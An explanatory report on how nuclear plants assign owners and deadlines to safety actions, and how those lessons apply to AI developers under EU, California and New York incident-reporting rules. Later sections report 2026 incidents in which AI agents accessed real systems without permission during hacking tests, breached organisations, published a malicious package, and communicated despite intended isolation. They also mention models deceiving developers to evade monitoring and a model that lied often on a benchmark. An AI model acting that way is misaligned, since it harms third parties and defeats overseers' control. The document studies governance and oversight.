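In a European exercise in the 1980s, teams of specialists analysed the same tasks and produced estimates that sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more, even when they used the same method. Barry Kirwan got more encouraging results in the 1990s, when he asked 30 British assessors to estimate error rates that he already knew. They used the handbook's method or one of two others, and about 72% of their estimates came within a factor of ten of the true rate. That may be accurate enough to find the weakest part of a plant, but it is not accurate enough to promise a regulator a rate of 12 lost actions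 in 10,000.

The comparison between independent and trusting checkers is more reliable than any single figure in the tables, and hospital evidence supports it. When German surgeons deliberately stated wrong details before operations, their colleagues let nearly half of the errors pass. That rate is far closer to the handbook's figure for high dependence than to its figure for an independent check, although spotting a spoken error is a different task from checking a switch.

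### False records

These calculations assume that whoever signs for a check has done it. Between 2012 and 2014, fire-watch staff at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts signed for patrols they had not carried out. An hourly patrol is easy to fake because the person who skips it also fills in the log, and a skipped patrol leaves no trace unless there is a fire.

VTDigger (2017) reports a similar case at Vermont Yankee, a closed nuclear plant where spent fuel remained on site. A technician was supposed to carry out daily tests of the monitors that check workers for radioactive contamination as they leave controlled areas. Between 19 January and 20 September 2016, the technician initialled forms and made log entries for tests that had not taken place. The monitors' hard drives revealed the false entries because they stored a record of each real test, and the missing tests clustered on shifts assigned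 to one person.

The technician denied it. The plant's owner, Entergy, called it a "personal accountability issue" and dismissed the technician. The NRC issued a violation at its lowest level of severity and found no evidence that the monitors had failed. They were built to switch off if something went wrong, and they had worked on the days before and after the missed tests.

Entergy then reviewed other technicians' records, the monitors' data for the first half of 2017 and similar monitors at its other sites. It found two more entries by the same technician for laboratory drain inspections that had apparently not taken place, but otherwise only minor discrepancies. These reviews suggest that the problem was confined to one person. Entergy could easily have discovered it sooner, because the data had been on the hard drives since January, but the company looked only after an NRC investigator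 asked for the data in November.

A supervisor does not need to compare every entry. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false and the supervisor compares *n* of them, chosen at random, with a record that the worker did not write, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one entry in five is false, ten comparisons have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false entry. If one in twenty is false, 25 comparisons have a 72% chance. If one in a hundred is false, 25 comparisons have only a 22% chance, so a sample with no false entries doesn't prove that every entry is true.

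A supervisor can check a worker's sign-off against door card-reader logs, alarm histories and the data stored in the instrument under test. A second signature is much weaker evidence, because two people can sign without looking. One mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since clocks drift and card readers fail, so the supervisor should ask the worker about it before drawing a conclusion.

The supervisor should also walk the route or do the test. If an hourly round takes 70 minutes, the schedule forces staff to either report that they are late every hour or lie about it. If a test has no apparent purpose, somebody should explain why it is done or remove it.

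### Owners and culprits

Staff have good reason to fear that whoever owns an action will be blamed when it goes wrong. If they expect punishment, they will avoid becoming owners, wait too long to escalate problems and hide near misses. The organisation will then know less about which actions are going wrong, even though every action has a named owner.

Writers on safety usually recommend a just culture. James Reason, the British psychologist who did most to develop the idea, described it in 1997 as an atmosphere in which people trust that they can report mistakes and also know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. David Marx, who popularised it in American hospitals, teaches managers to console people who make a slip, coach those who take a risky shortcut, and punish those who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk.

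The LaSalle engineer who forgot to give the order made a slip. One of Reason's tests is whether another person with the same training might well have done the same in that situation. With no alarm and no deputy, plenty of engineers might have. Disciplining this engineer would have left the next one just as likely to forget. Coaching seems more suitable for the San Onofre fire watch who left the post to talk to somebody, unless it was a habit. The Vermont Yankee technician's case is different because making false entries over eight months is deliberate and deprives everybody else of the chance to correct the problem.

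NRC's *The Human Performance Evaluation Process*, written for inspectors in 2002, similarly traces most ordinary errors to weaknesses in a plant's own programmes, such as training, overtime policies and shift handovers. It adds that a single error seldom causes a significant event, because designers build nuclear systems to tolerate one. An investigation that stops at the owner's name will therefore usually miss something the plant could have fixed.

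Managers can't correct mistakes they don't hear about, and there is some evidence that protecting people who report mistakes produces more reports. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report most mistakes without penalty. Its air traffic service received about 980 reports in the following year, up from about 15 the year before. Many were probably minor events that controllers had never had a reason to report, and the increase does not show that flying became safer.

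Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues that the line between acceptable and blameworthy mistakes depends on who draws it. Managers usually draw it once they know the outcome, and the same lapse looks more reckless if somebody has died. They may also have helped to cause the failure by cutting staff. Dekker would rather begin by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it.

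His objection is a strong reason to set the rules beforehand and have someone outside the owner's chain of command apply them. A workable set for actions with deadlines has three rules. Nobody faces discipline for escalating, even if the alarm is false. An owner who forgets helps redesign the reminder. Anyone who signs for work they know was not done faces discipline, whether or not harm resulted.

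Under such rules, a named entry can protect the owner. If a supervisor asked for a part at hour 10, escalated at hour 36 and recorded both, the register shows that the delay was in purchasing. Without the entry, whoever was on duty when the deadline passed tends to get the blame.

### Measures and how people game them

A plant needs several measures, because each one is easy to improve without making anybody safer.

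| Measure | How to calculate it | How people can game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share done on time | Actions finished with the required proof by the original deadline, divided by all actions due | Extend deadlines, accept weak proof or add easy actions | Keep the original deadline, sample the proof and report serious actions separately |
| Margin left | Time remaining at completion, divided by the full length of the clock | Set generous deadlines or start the clock late | Count from discovery and review how deadlines are set |
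| Actions without an accepted owner | Open actions that nobody has accepted, and the hours each has waited | Accept everything in bulk, or enter the supervisor's name by default | Ask some of the named owners what they own |
| Spot checks | Share of owners who know the deadline, next step and proof, and share of records that match independent data | Warn people, rehearse answers or visit only the best crews | Choose actions and times at random, and use some observers from other departments |

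A score on the first measure is only as reliable as the proof behind it. Davis-Besse would have scored well for a few hours in June 2016, after staff declared a disconnected channel operable.

The share of actions finished on time also changes slowly and is based on small numbers. If 36 of 40 actions finish on time in a month, the rate is 90%, but with so few actions, any underlying rate between about 77% and 96% is plausible. A rise to 38 the next month is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The percentage also doesn't show which four actions were late, and a late action on a generator matters more than late actions on three corridor lights.

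Margin, the time left before the deadline when an action is finished, can reveal a problem before any deadline is missed. Suppose repairs with a 72-hour limit used to finish with 24 hours left and now finish with 5. They are all still on time, but a single late delivery would now cause a miss. A very large margin can also be a bad sign, since crews may be rushing or somebody may have padded the deadline.

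For spot checks, *Guidance for Structured Behavioral Observations* recommends watching at least 25 activities in a week if observation is the main source of evidence, or 15 if it supplements other sources. A checklist should have no more than 15 items, because observers stop watching when they have to search a long form. Observers first watch several activities together, compare their answers and settle any differences. They keep the form even when they recorded nothing, so that everybody knows how many activities they watched. They write detailed notes only after the activity ends.

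The same draft warns that people may avoid sensitive subjects when an observer is present, which is another reason to question owners afterwards and compare records with machine data.

Reported problems can rise because staff have become more open about them. In 1996 Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams at two American hospitals and found that the better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. If a manager rewards crews for having few escalations, they will probably escalate less, even in weeks when they need help. It makes more sense to count the escalations that came early enough for somebody to act on them.

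A perfect score over many months is also a reason to look more closely, as it was at the children's hospital that recorded 100% compliance with its surgical checklist.

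## Deadlines and owners at AI developers

Nuclear plants have worked to legal deadlines for decades, but AI developers have had them only since 2025, when European rules for the most capable AI models took effect. The rules hold the company responsible for meeting the deadlines, and the company has to decide which of its staff will do so. That choice matters because an incident may pass from the engineers who notice it to security staff, lawyers and executives before anyone writes a report.

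### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fixed deadlines in days for these reports. The Code is voluntary. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcement only on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code.

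Two US states have set deadlines for AI developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadlines are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

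| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days | The same |
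| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | The same |
| California | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | The company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
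| California, and New York from 2027 | The company discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

In every row the company has the duty to report. None of the three texts specifies which employee must send the report or whose knowledge counts as the company's, so the start of the reporting period can be as disputed here as it was at Hanford.

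One incident can trigger several deadlines. Suppose someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and uses them in a way that injures a person and could soon injure others. The company learns all this at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Deadline | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | A warning to the police or another suitable authority |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | A report to New York |
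| Saturday 6 March | An initial report to the EU's AI Office |
| Tuesday 16 March | A report to California |
| Every four weeks after the initial EU report | An update to the AI Office, while the incident is unresolved |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | A final report to the AI Office |

A company that treats "report the incident" as one action could meet the California deadline and miss the other three. Each row needs its own entry in the action register, though one person may own them all. That person needs a deputy who works weekends. If staff learn the facts at 18:00 on a Friday, New York's 72-hour deadline falls at 18:00 on Monday, and an owner who returns at 09:00 that day has nine hours left to report.

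An owner doesn't need to delay the first report while engineers look for the cause, because the Code allows the root cause analysis to come later. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response and any advice for the authorities. The company may record that it doesn't yet have some of the information. California and New York likewise let the company amend its report if it learns more.

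#### What counts as an incident

The American definitions are much narrower than the European one. A critical safety incident in California or New York is one of four things:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
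- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would therefore often fall outside the American duties, while the Code would require its developer to report the breach within five days if it was serious. Deciding whether an incident qualifies needs its own owner and deadline, like the assessment of doubtful equipment at the weapons sites.

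Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies meet these deadlines. US nuclear plants' event reports are public, but California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office must publish anonymised, combined information about the reports every year from January 2027, and New York's office must do so from January 2028. Readers won't be able to link a late report to a company from these summaries.

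Penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

#### Deadlines without an incident

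Developers also have recurring deadlines and deadlines that fall before a release. Several apply only to large developers, which in both states means those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains a model's risks and why the company accepts them | By the time the model goes on the market | EU Code |
| Update that report for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions | EU Code |
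| Send the AI Office an updated report | Within five business days of the company approving it | EU Code |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | Before release or at the same time | California, New York |
| Review the company's safety framework | At least once a year (large developers) | California, New York |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days (large developers) | California, New York |
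| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months or on another schedule (large developers) | California, New York |

A company whose report isn't ready can delay the release, just as the Davis-Besse crew could have held power below 45%. Alternatively, the Code allows a company to deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

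Some other deadlines depend on the company's own decisions. The company has five business days to send an update after approving it, but the Code says only that the company should finish most updates within "a reasonable amount of time". In California, a large developer can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York the office has to agree to the change.

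New York comes closest to requiring named people. The bill text requires every large developer to file the name and contact details of a first, second and third contact, and to file again when this information changes materially. The contacts receive inquiries from officials, but the law does not make them responsible for sending incident reports on time. A company could give them that job too, as an owner and two deputies, and would then have three names on file for each deadline.

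### Who owns risk under the EU Code

The Code is more specific than the American laws about how a company should divide responsibility. It sets out four responsibilities for "systemic risk", the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A company is presumed to comply if it follows the arrangement below, so far as that suits the risks of its models.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
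|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watching over how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as the audit committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product |
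| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | An internal audit chief or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Smaller companies may use simpler versions. Oversight, for example, can go mainly to one board member.

The Code gives ownership to the people with the most reason to release a model. One advantage is that the head of research can stop a training run and move staff to a safety problem, while a risk officer may need permission. But the same executive may lose revenue or prestige if the work stops. To address this conflict, the Code requires another executive, with no responsibility for research or product, to monitor the owners. The board must also ensure that everyone with one of these responsibilities has enough staff, money, information and computing power.

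This arrangement assigns standing duties, which someone still has to turn into actions with deadlines. A duty such as "managing the response to serious incidents" does not settle who will write to the AI Office by Saturday. Two executives could also own parts of the same incident. If an unreleased model causes harm during a test, the head of research might expect the head of security to report it, while the head of security might expect the lawyers to. The Code lets owners pass responsibilities down to operational managers, so in a larger company more people could assume that somebody else is reporting. The section on responsibilities does not require deputies or explicit acceptance of duties.

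It does include a sensible test of whether people will speak up. Its signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who tells the authorities about a risk.

### Whom the companies name

#### Anthropic

Anthropic comes closest to having a single owner. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 8 July version, the officer oversees the policy, approves relevant decisions on developing or releasing models, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports that staff have broken the rules.

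For evaluations, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what the company may do next. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

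In the policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. When a Risk Report requires outside review, the reviewers should receive it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

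The policy's governance section names a post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but not the person who holds it. It mentions no deputy for the officer and assigns nobody to respond to incidents. As a second route for complaints, staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must be able to reach a board member.

Anthropic handles its statutory duties in other documents. It published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the California law, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She criticises the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy.

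Anthropic has weakened its rule on pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The July version promises a delay if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. A pause therefore depends partly on a judgement about other companies. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans.

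#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An advisory group can bring in more expertise than one officer, but it is poorly suited to meeting deadlines unless one member is responsible for calling the meeting and sending the recommendation on time.

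OpenAI also has a post for running the framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that the company was looking for a head of preparedness in late December 2025 to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. While a post like this is vacant, another named person has to accept its open actions.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to the new laws. It has sections on identifying and responding to critical incidents, reporting them to outsiders and allocating responsibility for risk. According to Blockport's partial summary (*OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*), automated monitoring, an employee or a user can raise an incident. Response teams then follow an incident response plan to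 contain it and investigate its cause, scope and impact.

Blockport also reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for legal compliance in the EU, and OpenAI OpCo LLC in California. This identifies the company a regulator would pursue, but not the person an engineer should call at midnight. The summary names some posts, including the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, but only to say who may propose changes to the document.

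#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 listed several internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve a safety plan. This is weaker than naming one post or one committee, because staff still have to work out which council applies before anyone can own the decision.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, criticises Google DeepMind in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute says it is unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of the executives, and it recommends appointing an executive risk officer.

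#### How the companies compare

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The results for four of the companies were:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | F |

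The order matches how clearly each company identifies a decision-maker, but the grades don't measure that alone. Governance and accountability, for example, also covers company structure and whistleblower protection. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the incidents that became known that summer.

The index also urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That power makes it clear who makes the final decision, but it is risky because the only people who can stop a release may also be under the most pressure to approve it.

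### Three incidents in 2026

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself, often using the internet or other software. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into computer systems without permission. The dates show how quickly the companies found out and responded, but reveal little about who was responsible for each step.

#### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

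In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. The case with the longest delay involved a portal for Medicare, the government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2026 | Access to the portal |
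| August | OpenAI knows about it |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the government |
| October | The response draws criticism as not good enough |

The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found out sometime in August, between 10 and 40 days before the government did.

If the access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, an initial report would have been due within five days, so 10 September would have been too late even if the access was discovered on 31 August. The California deadline probably did not apply unless the access injured somebody or involved the kind of deception the law describes. New York's law was not yet in force.

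The incident reporting provisions in those rules also would not have required the developer to tell whoever ran the affected system. Reports under them go to the EU's AI Office and to state offices in California and New York. Other laws or contracts may require the developer to notify the system's operator. When a hospital, company or government department may have had its data exposed, notifying that organization is the most urgent action, so it needs a separate entry in the register.

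The dates do not show who at OpenAI first knew, who had to decide whether to tell the government, or whether anyone had set a deadline for doing so. An owner with a five-day limit and a requirement to escalate at the halfway mark would have gone to a senior executive on the third day.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (both August 2026) cover the attack on the company and what followed.

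| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI says that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports |
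| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run of this kind |

The victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. By then the attack had been over for a week. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Records of their activity therefore existed. The monitors at Vermont Yankee had also stored evidence of missed tests for months before anyone looked. In both cases, the useful question is who had the job of reading the data, and how often.

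OpenAI moved to contain the agents the same day it made the connection. That is a good response time, but it is measured from discovery, so it leaves out the time before anyone noticed.

Under the EU Code, the five days would have started when OpenAI became aware that its models were involved, which puts the deadline at about 25 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began eight days later. In California, the answer depends on whether the agents' behaviour counts as deceiving their developer to evade its controls. A lawyer could argue either side, because the agents were in a test at the time, but it was a test of hacking ability and wasn't designed to bring out deception.

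The chronology identifies only companies. The only public information about ownership is that OpenAI's plan assigns incidents to response teams. A company may have assigned people to the response internally without publishing their names, but the public can't tell whether a failed handover, an unread alert or a missing monitor caused the delay.

#### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's cases came from tests that its staff had set up wrongly or failed to isolate. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports the company's disclosure.

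| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The earliest of the misconfigured tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that three of its models breached three real organisations |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* |
| By 11 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |

The disclosure came between three and four months after the earliest test. That interval includes time before anyone knew about the incidents, so it can't show whether anyone was slow to report them. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

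Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The post of 31 August describes these as decisions by the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on development plans after a risk assessment, so they are the people most likely to have approved the pause. However, the policy does not specifically give them the job of stopping a test that has gone wrong.

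The breaches also show that somebody has to confirm, before a test of hacking ability begins, that the model can't reach real systems. Like the trip system at Davis-Besse, this check needs a hold point. One person configures the test, a second tries to reach an outside address from inside it, and the test can't start until that attempt has failed.

### Earlier missed deadlines

Before the law set any deadlines, AI companies missed ones they had voluntarily promised to meet, so nobody could fine them for being late.

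In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed some evaluations three days late during the first year of its policy and had found some of the requirements unclear, according to AI Productivity. The delay was short, since the interval between evaluations was then three months, and little suggests that it did any harm. The disclosure is useful because it shows that somebody had compared the completion dates with the schedule. Anthropic also said that Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, had become Responsible Scaling Officer and that it was hiring another manager to coordinate the work across teams.

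xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much later. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version came in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. Publishing the draft on time met the date without delivering the document, much as a tick in a register can close an action that nobody has finished. A definition of proof, such as "thresholds and safeguards stated for every risk", would have kept the action open.

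The August version of xAI's framework barred the company from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The *AI Safety Index* found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, which would mean that nobody had the job of stopping a release when a score was too high.

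Google's case concerned a promise in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a demanding reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the earlier ones applied, then added that Google had carried out more before the launch. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. If she is right, users had it for seven days before the document appeared. This is compatible with Google's statement that it did further tests, so Google may have missed the deadline for publishing rather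 than for testing.

OpenAI and its critics disagreed that month about when the company's framework required certain safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, and critics said that this level required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

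Her group exists to criticise these companies, and each of them disputes or explains part of her account. The strongest support for her argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's original policy. He said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to slow down. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the deadlines for all the required actions begin only when someone declares that a threshold has been crossed, and at these companies that person usually works for the firm that would have to stop.

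## How far nuclear practice carries over to AI development

An AI developer could copy a nuclear plant's register and handover forms in a week. Whether these tools would help depends on how good the evidence from nuclear plants is and how closely the developer's work resembles a plant's.

### How good the nuclear evidence is

Event reports are good evidence of how people lose track of an action but poor evidence of how often they do, because plants file them only when something has gone wrong. The contractor at Robinson missed four or five hourly fire patrols. Four misses would be 2.4% of the 168 rounds in a week, but less than 0.05% of the 8,760 rounds in a year.

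Reports that cover only missed actions also make it hard to tell whether naming an owner helps. Suppose a plant has 1,000 actions, of which 950 have a named owner and 50 do not. Staff miss 19 of the owned actions (2%) and 5 of the others (10%). Someone who read only the reports of the 24 misses would see that 79% had an owner and might conclude that owners make no difference.

Industry trends don't settle the question either, because plants made several changes over the same period. American reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the 1980s. In those decades, plants widely adopted briefings, place-keeping and three-way communication, but they also bought better equipment, trained crews on simulators and closed some of the weaker reactors. The Department of Energy took its human performance methods from practices "found useful in the commercial nuclear power industry" and says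 organisations using them report better quality and productivity, but this evidence comes from the adopters themselves.

No controlled study of these tools at a nuclear plant appears to have been published. In *Which Human Performance Tools Work and Which Ones Don't?*, Paradies (2019) wrote that he knew of no research testing the tools as a set and could find none on about half of them. He considered procedure use and place-keeping fairly well proven. Paradies sells courses on preventing human error, so he has an interest in finding fault with rival methods, but Nordic researchers reached a similar view.

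For *Human performance tools in nuclear power plant maintenance activities* (2015), Oedewald, Skjerve and colleagues did three case studies at Nordic plants and surveyed specialists around the world. The benefits included fewer workplace accidents and less repeated work, but they thought it might be difficult to prove any improvement in nuclear safety indicators. Maintenance workers generally liked the tools when they saw them as help in doing good work, but less so when they saw them as a way to control staff. Oedewald and colleagues also warned plants not to use the tools to make up for poor working conditions.

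Nuclear plants' own paperwork is incomplete evidence of how staff assign responsibility. *Participative development for improving nuclear safety* (Teperi, Kuula and colleagues, 2022) examined 825 comments that Finnish maintenance supervisors had entered in a work permit system after pre-job briefings. About a quarter of the comments included a bare confirmation that the briefing had taken place, and few recorded who was responsible for what. In 2020, 40% of the briefings at the two higher levels left no comment at all. The researchers also read ten sets of briefing minutes, all of which listed responsibilities and contact persons, probably because most followed a template with headings. That is a reason to give a register of safety actions a required owner field. But as Teperi and colleagues acknowledge, neither the comments nor the minutes show what people actually discussed.

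Solberg and Kwei-Narh (2023), in *Human Performance Improvement Tools and Situation Awareness*, offer a plausible theory of why the tools should work. They matched twelve of the tools to the errors each might prevent. For example, a pre-job briefing should give workers a better mental picture of the task. They did not test any of this, and they call for experiments that would.

The nuclear cases are therefore most useful for finding weak points in a procedure. The hospital trials of handovers and the trials of supervisors' conversations are better evidence of how much a practice helps, although they too come from workplaces very different from an AI company.

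### Six differences between the settings

| At a nuclear plant | What survives at an AI developer | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards and tested procedures | A written trigger, deadline and proof for each action, and hold points | Procedures for types of response, such as disconnecting a model, because nobody can list every fault | Time limits calculated from a safety analysis |
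| Licensed staff | Checking that an owner has the knowledge, authority and time | The company tests people in drills and lists who may stop a model | Treating a job title as proof of competence |
| Fixed shifts | Spoken acceptance and a logged time of transfer | Each urgent action gets its own handover time, and both owners look at the same live data | Waiting for the relief to walk in |
| A regulator on site | Independent checks inside the company | Outside reviewers read a sample of the register | Expecting an inspector to notice a false completion the same day |
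| Stable equipment | Repeating checks after every change | Entries that name the exact model version and settings | Relying on an earlier version's safe record |
| People doing the work | One human owner and a human deputy | Instructions backed by limits that software enforces | Accepting an agent's word that it owns the action or has finished |

AI developers have nothing comparable to the safety analysis behind a nuclear completion time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that AI systems can have many designs and fail in many ways, whereas reactor incidents follow fewer patterns. The chance that an AI safeguard will fail is also harder to estimate. An AI company's one-hour limit for containing a model is therefore a judgement, which the company should revise after drills and real incidents.

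Nuclear operators sometimes face unfamiliar hazards, however. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had trained for the faults they expected, then met a combination outside that training. Solberg and Kwei-Narh say that even ordinary maintenance procedures are sometimes wrong or incomplete. For such cases, plants teach workers to stop when unsure and call someone who knows more. This practice suits AI testing well, though workers have to understand the task well enough to notice that something is odd.

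The tools also assume a certain kind of worker. *Human performance tools as a part of programmatic human performance improvement* describes the tools as working practices used mainly by control room and maintenance staff. A supervisor who assigns an action to a licensed reactor operator knows that the operator has passed an examination on that plant. An engineer who tests AI models needs no licence and may not be allowed to stop another team's test. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. An AI company should settle who has that authority before it puts anyone on call.

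AI engineers may hand work to an office in a time zone eight hours away, or just stop at the end of the day. The incoming engineer can accept the work aloud over the phone, as nuclear operators do in person, and a shared view of the live logs can replace much of the operators' walk along the control panels. Because the outgoing engineer isn't waiting at a desk to be relieved, as a nuclear operator would be, the deputy needs to know when each handover is due and check that it has happened.

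The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at US plants, and at Davis-Besse inspectors challenged the false declaration about the level instrument within hours. The European, Californian and New York rules for AI developers do not station government inspectors at the companies. Companies write and apply their own safety policies, an arrangement that Barkett and colleagues compare to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers. An outside reviewer therefore adds little if the company controls what the reviewer may see or publish.

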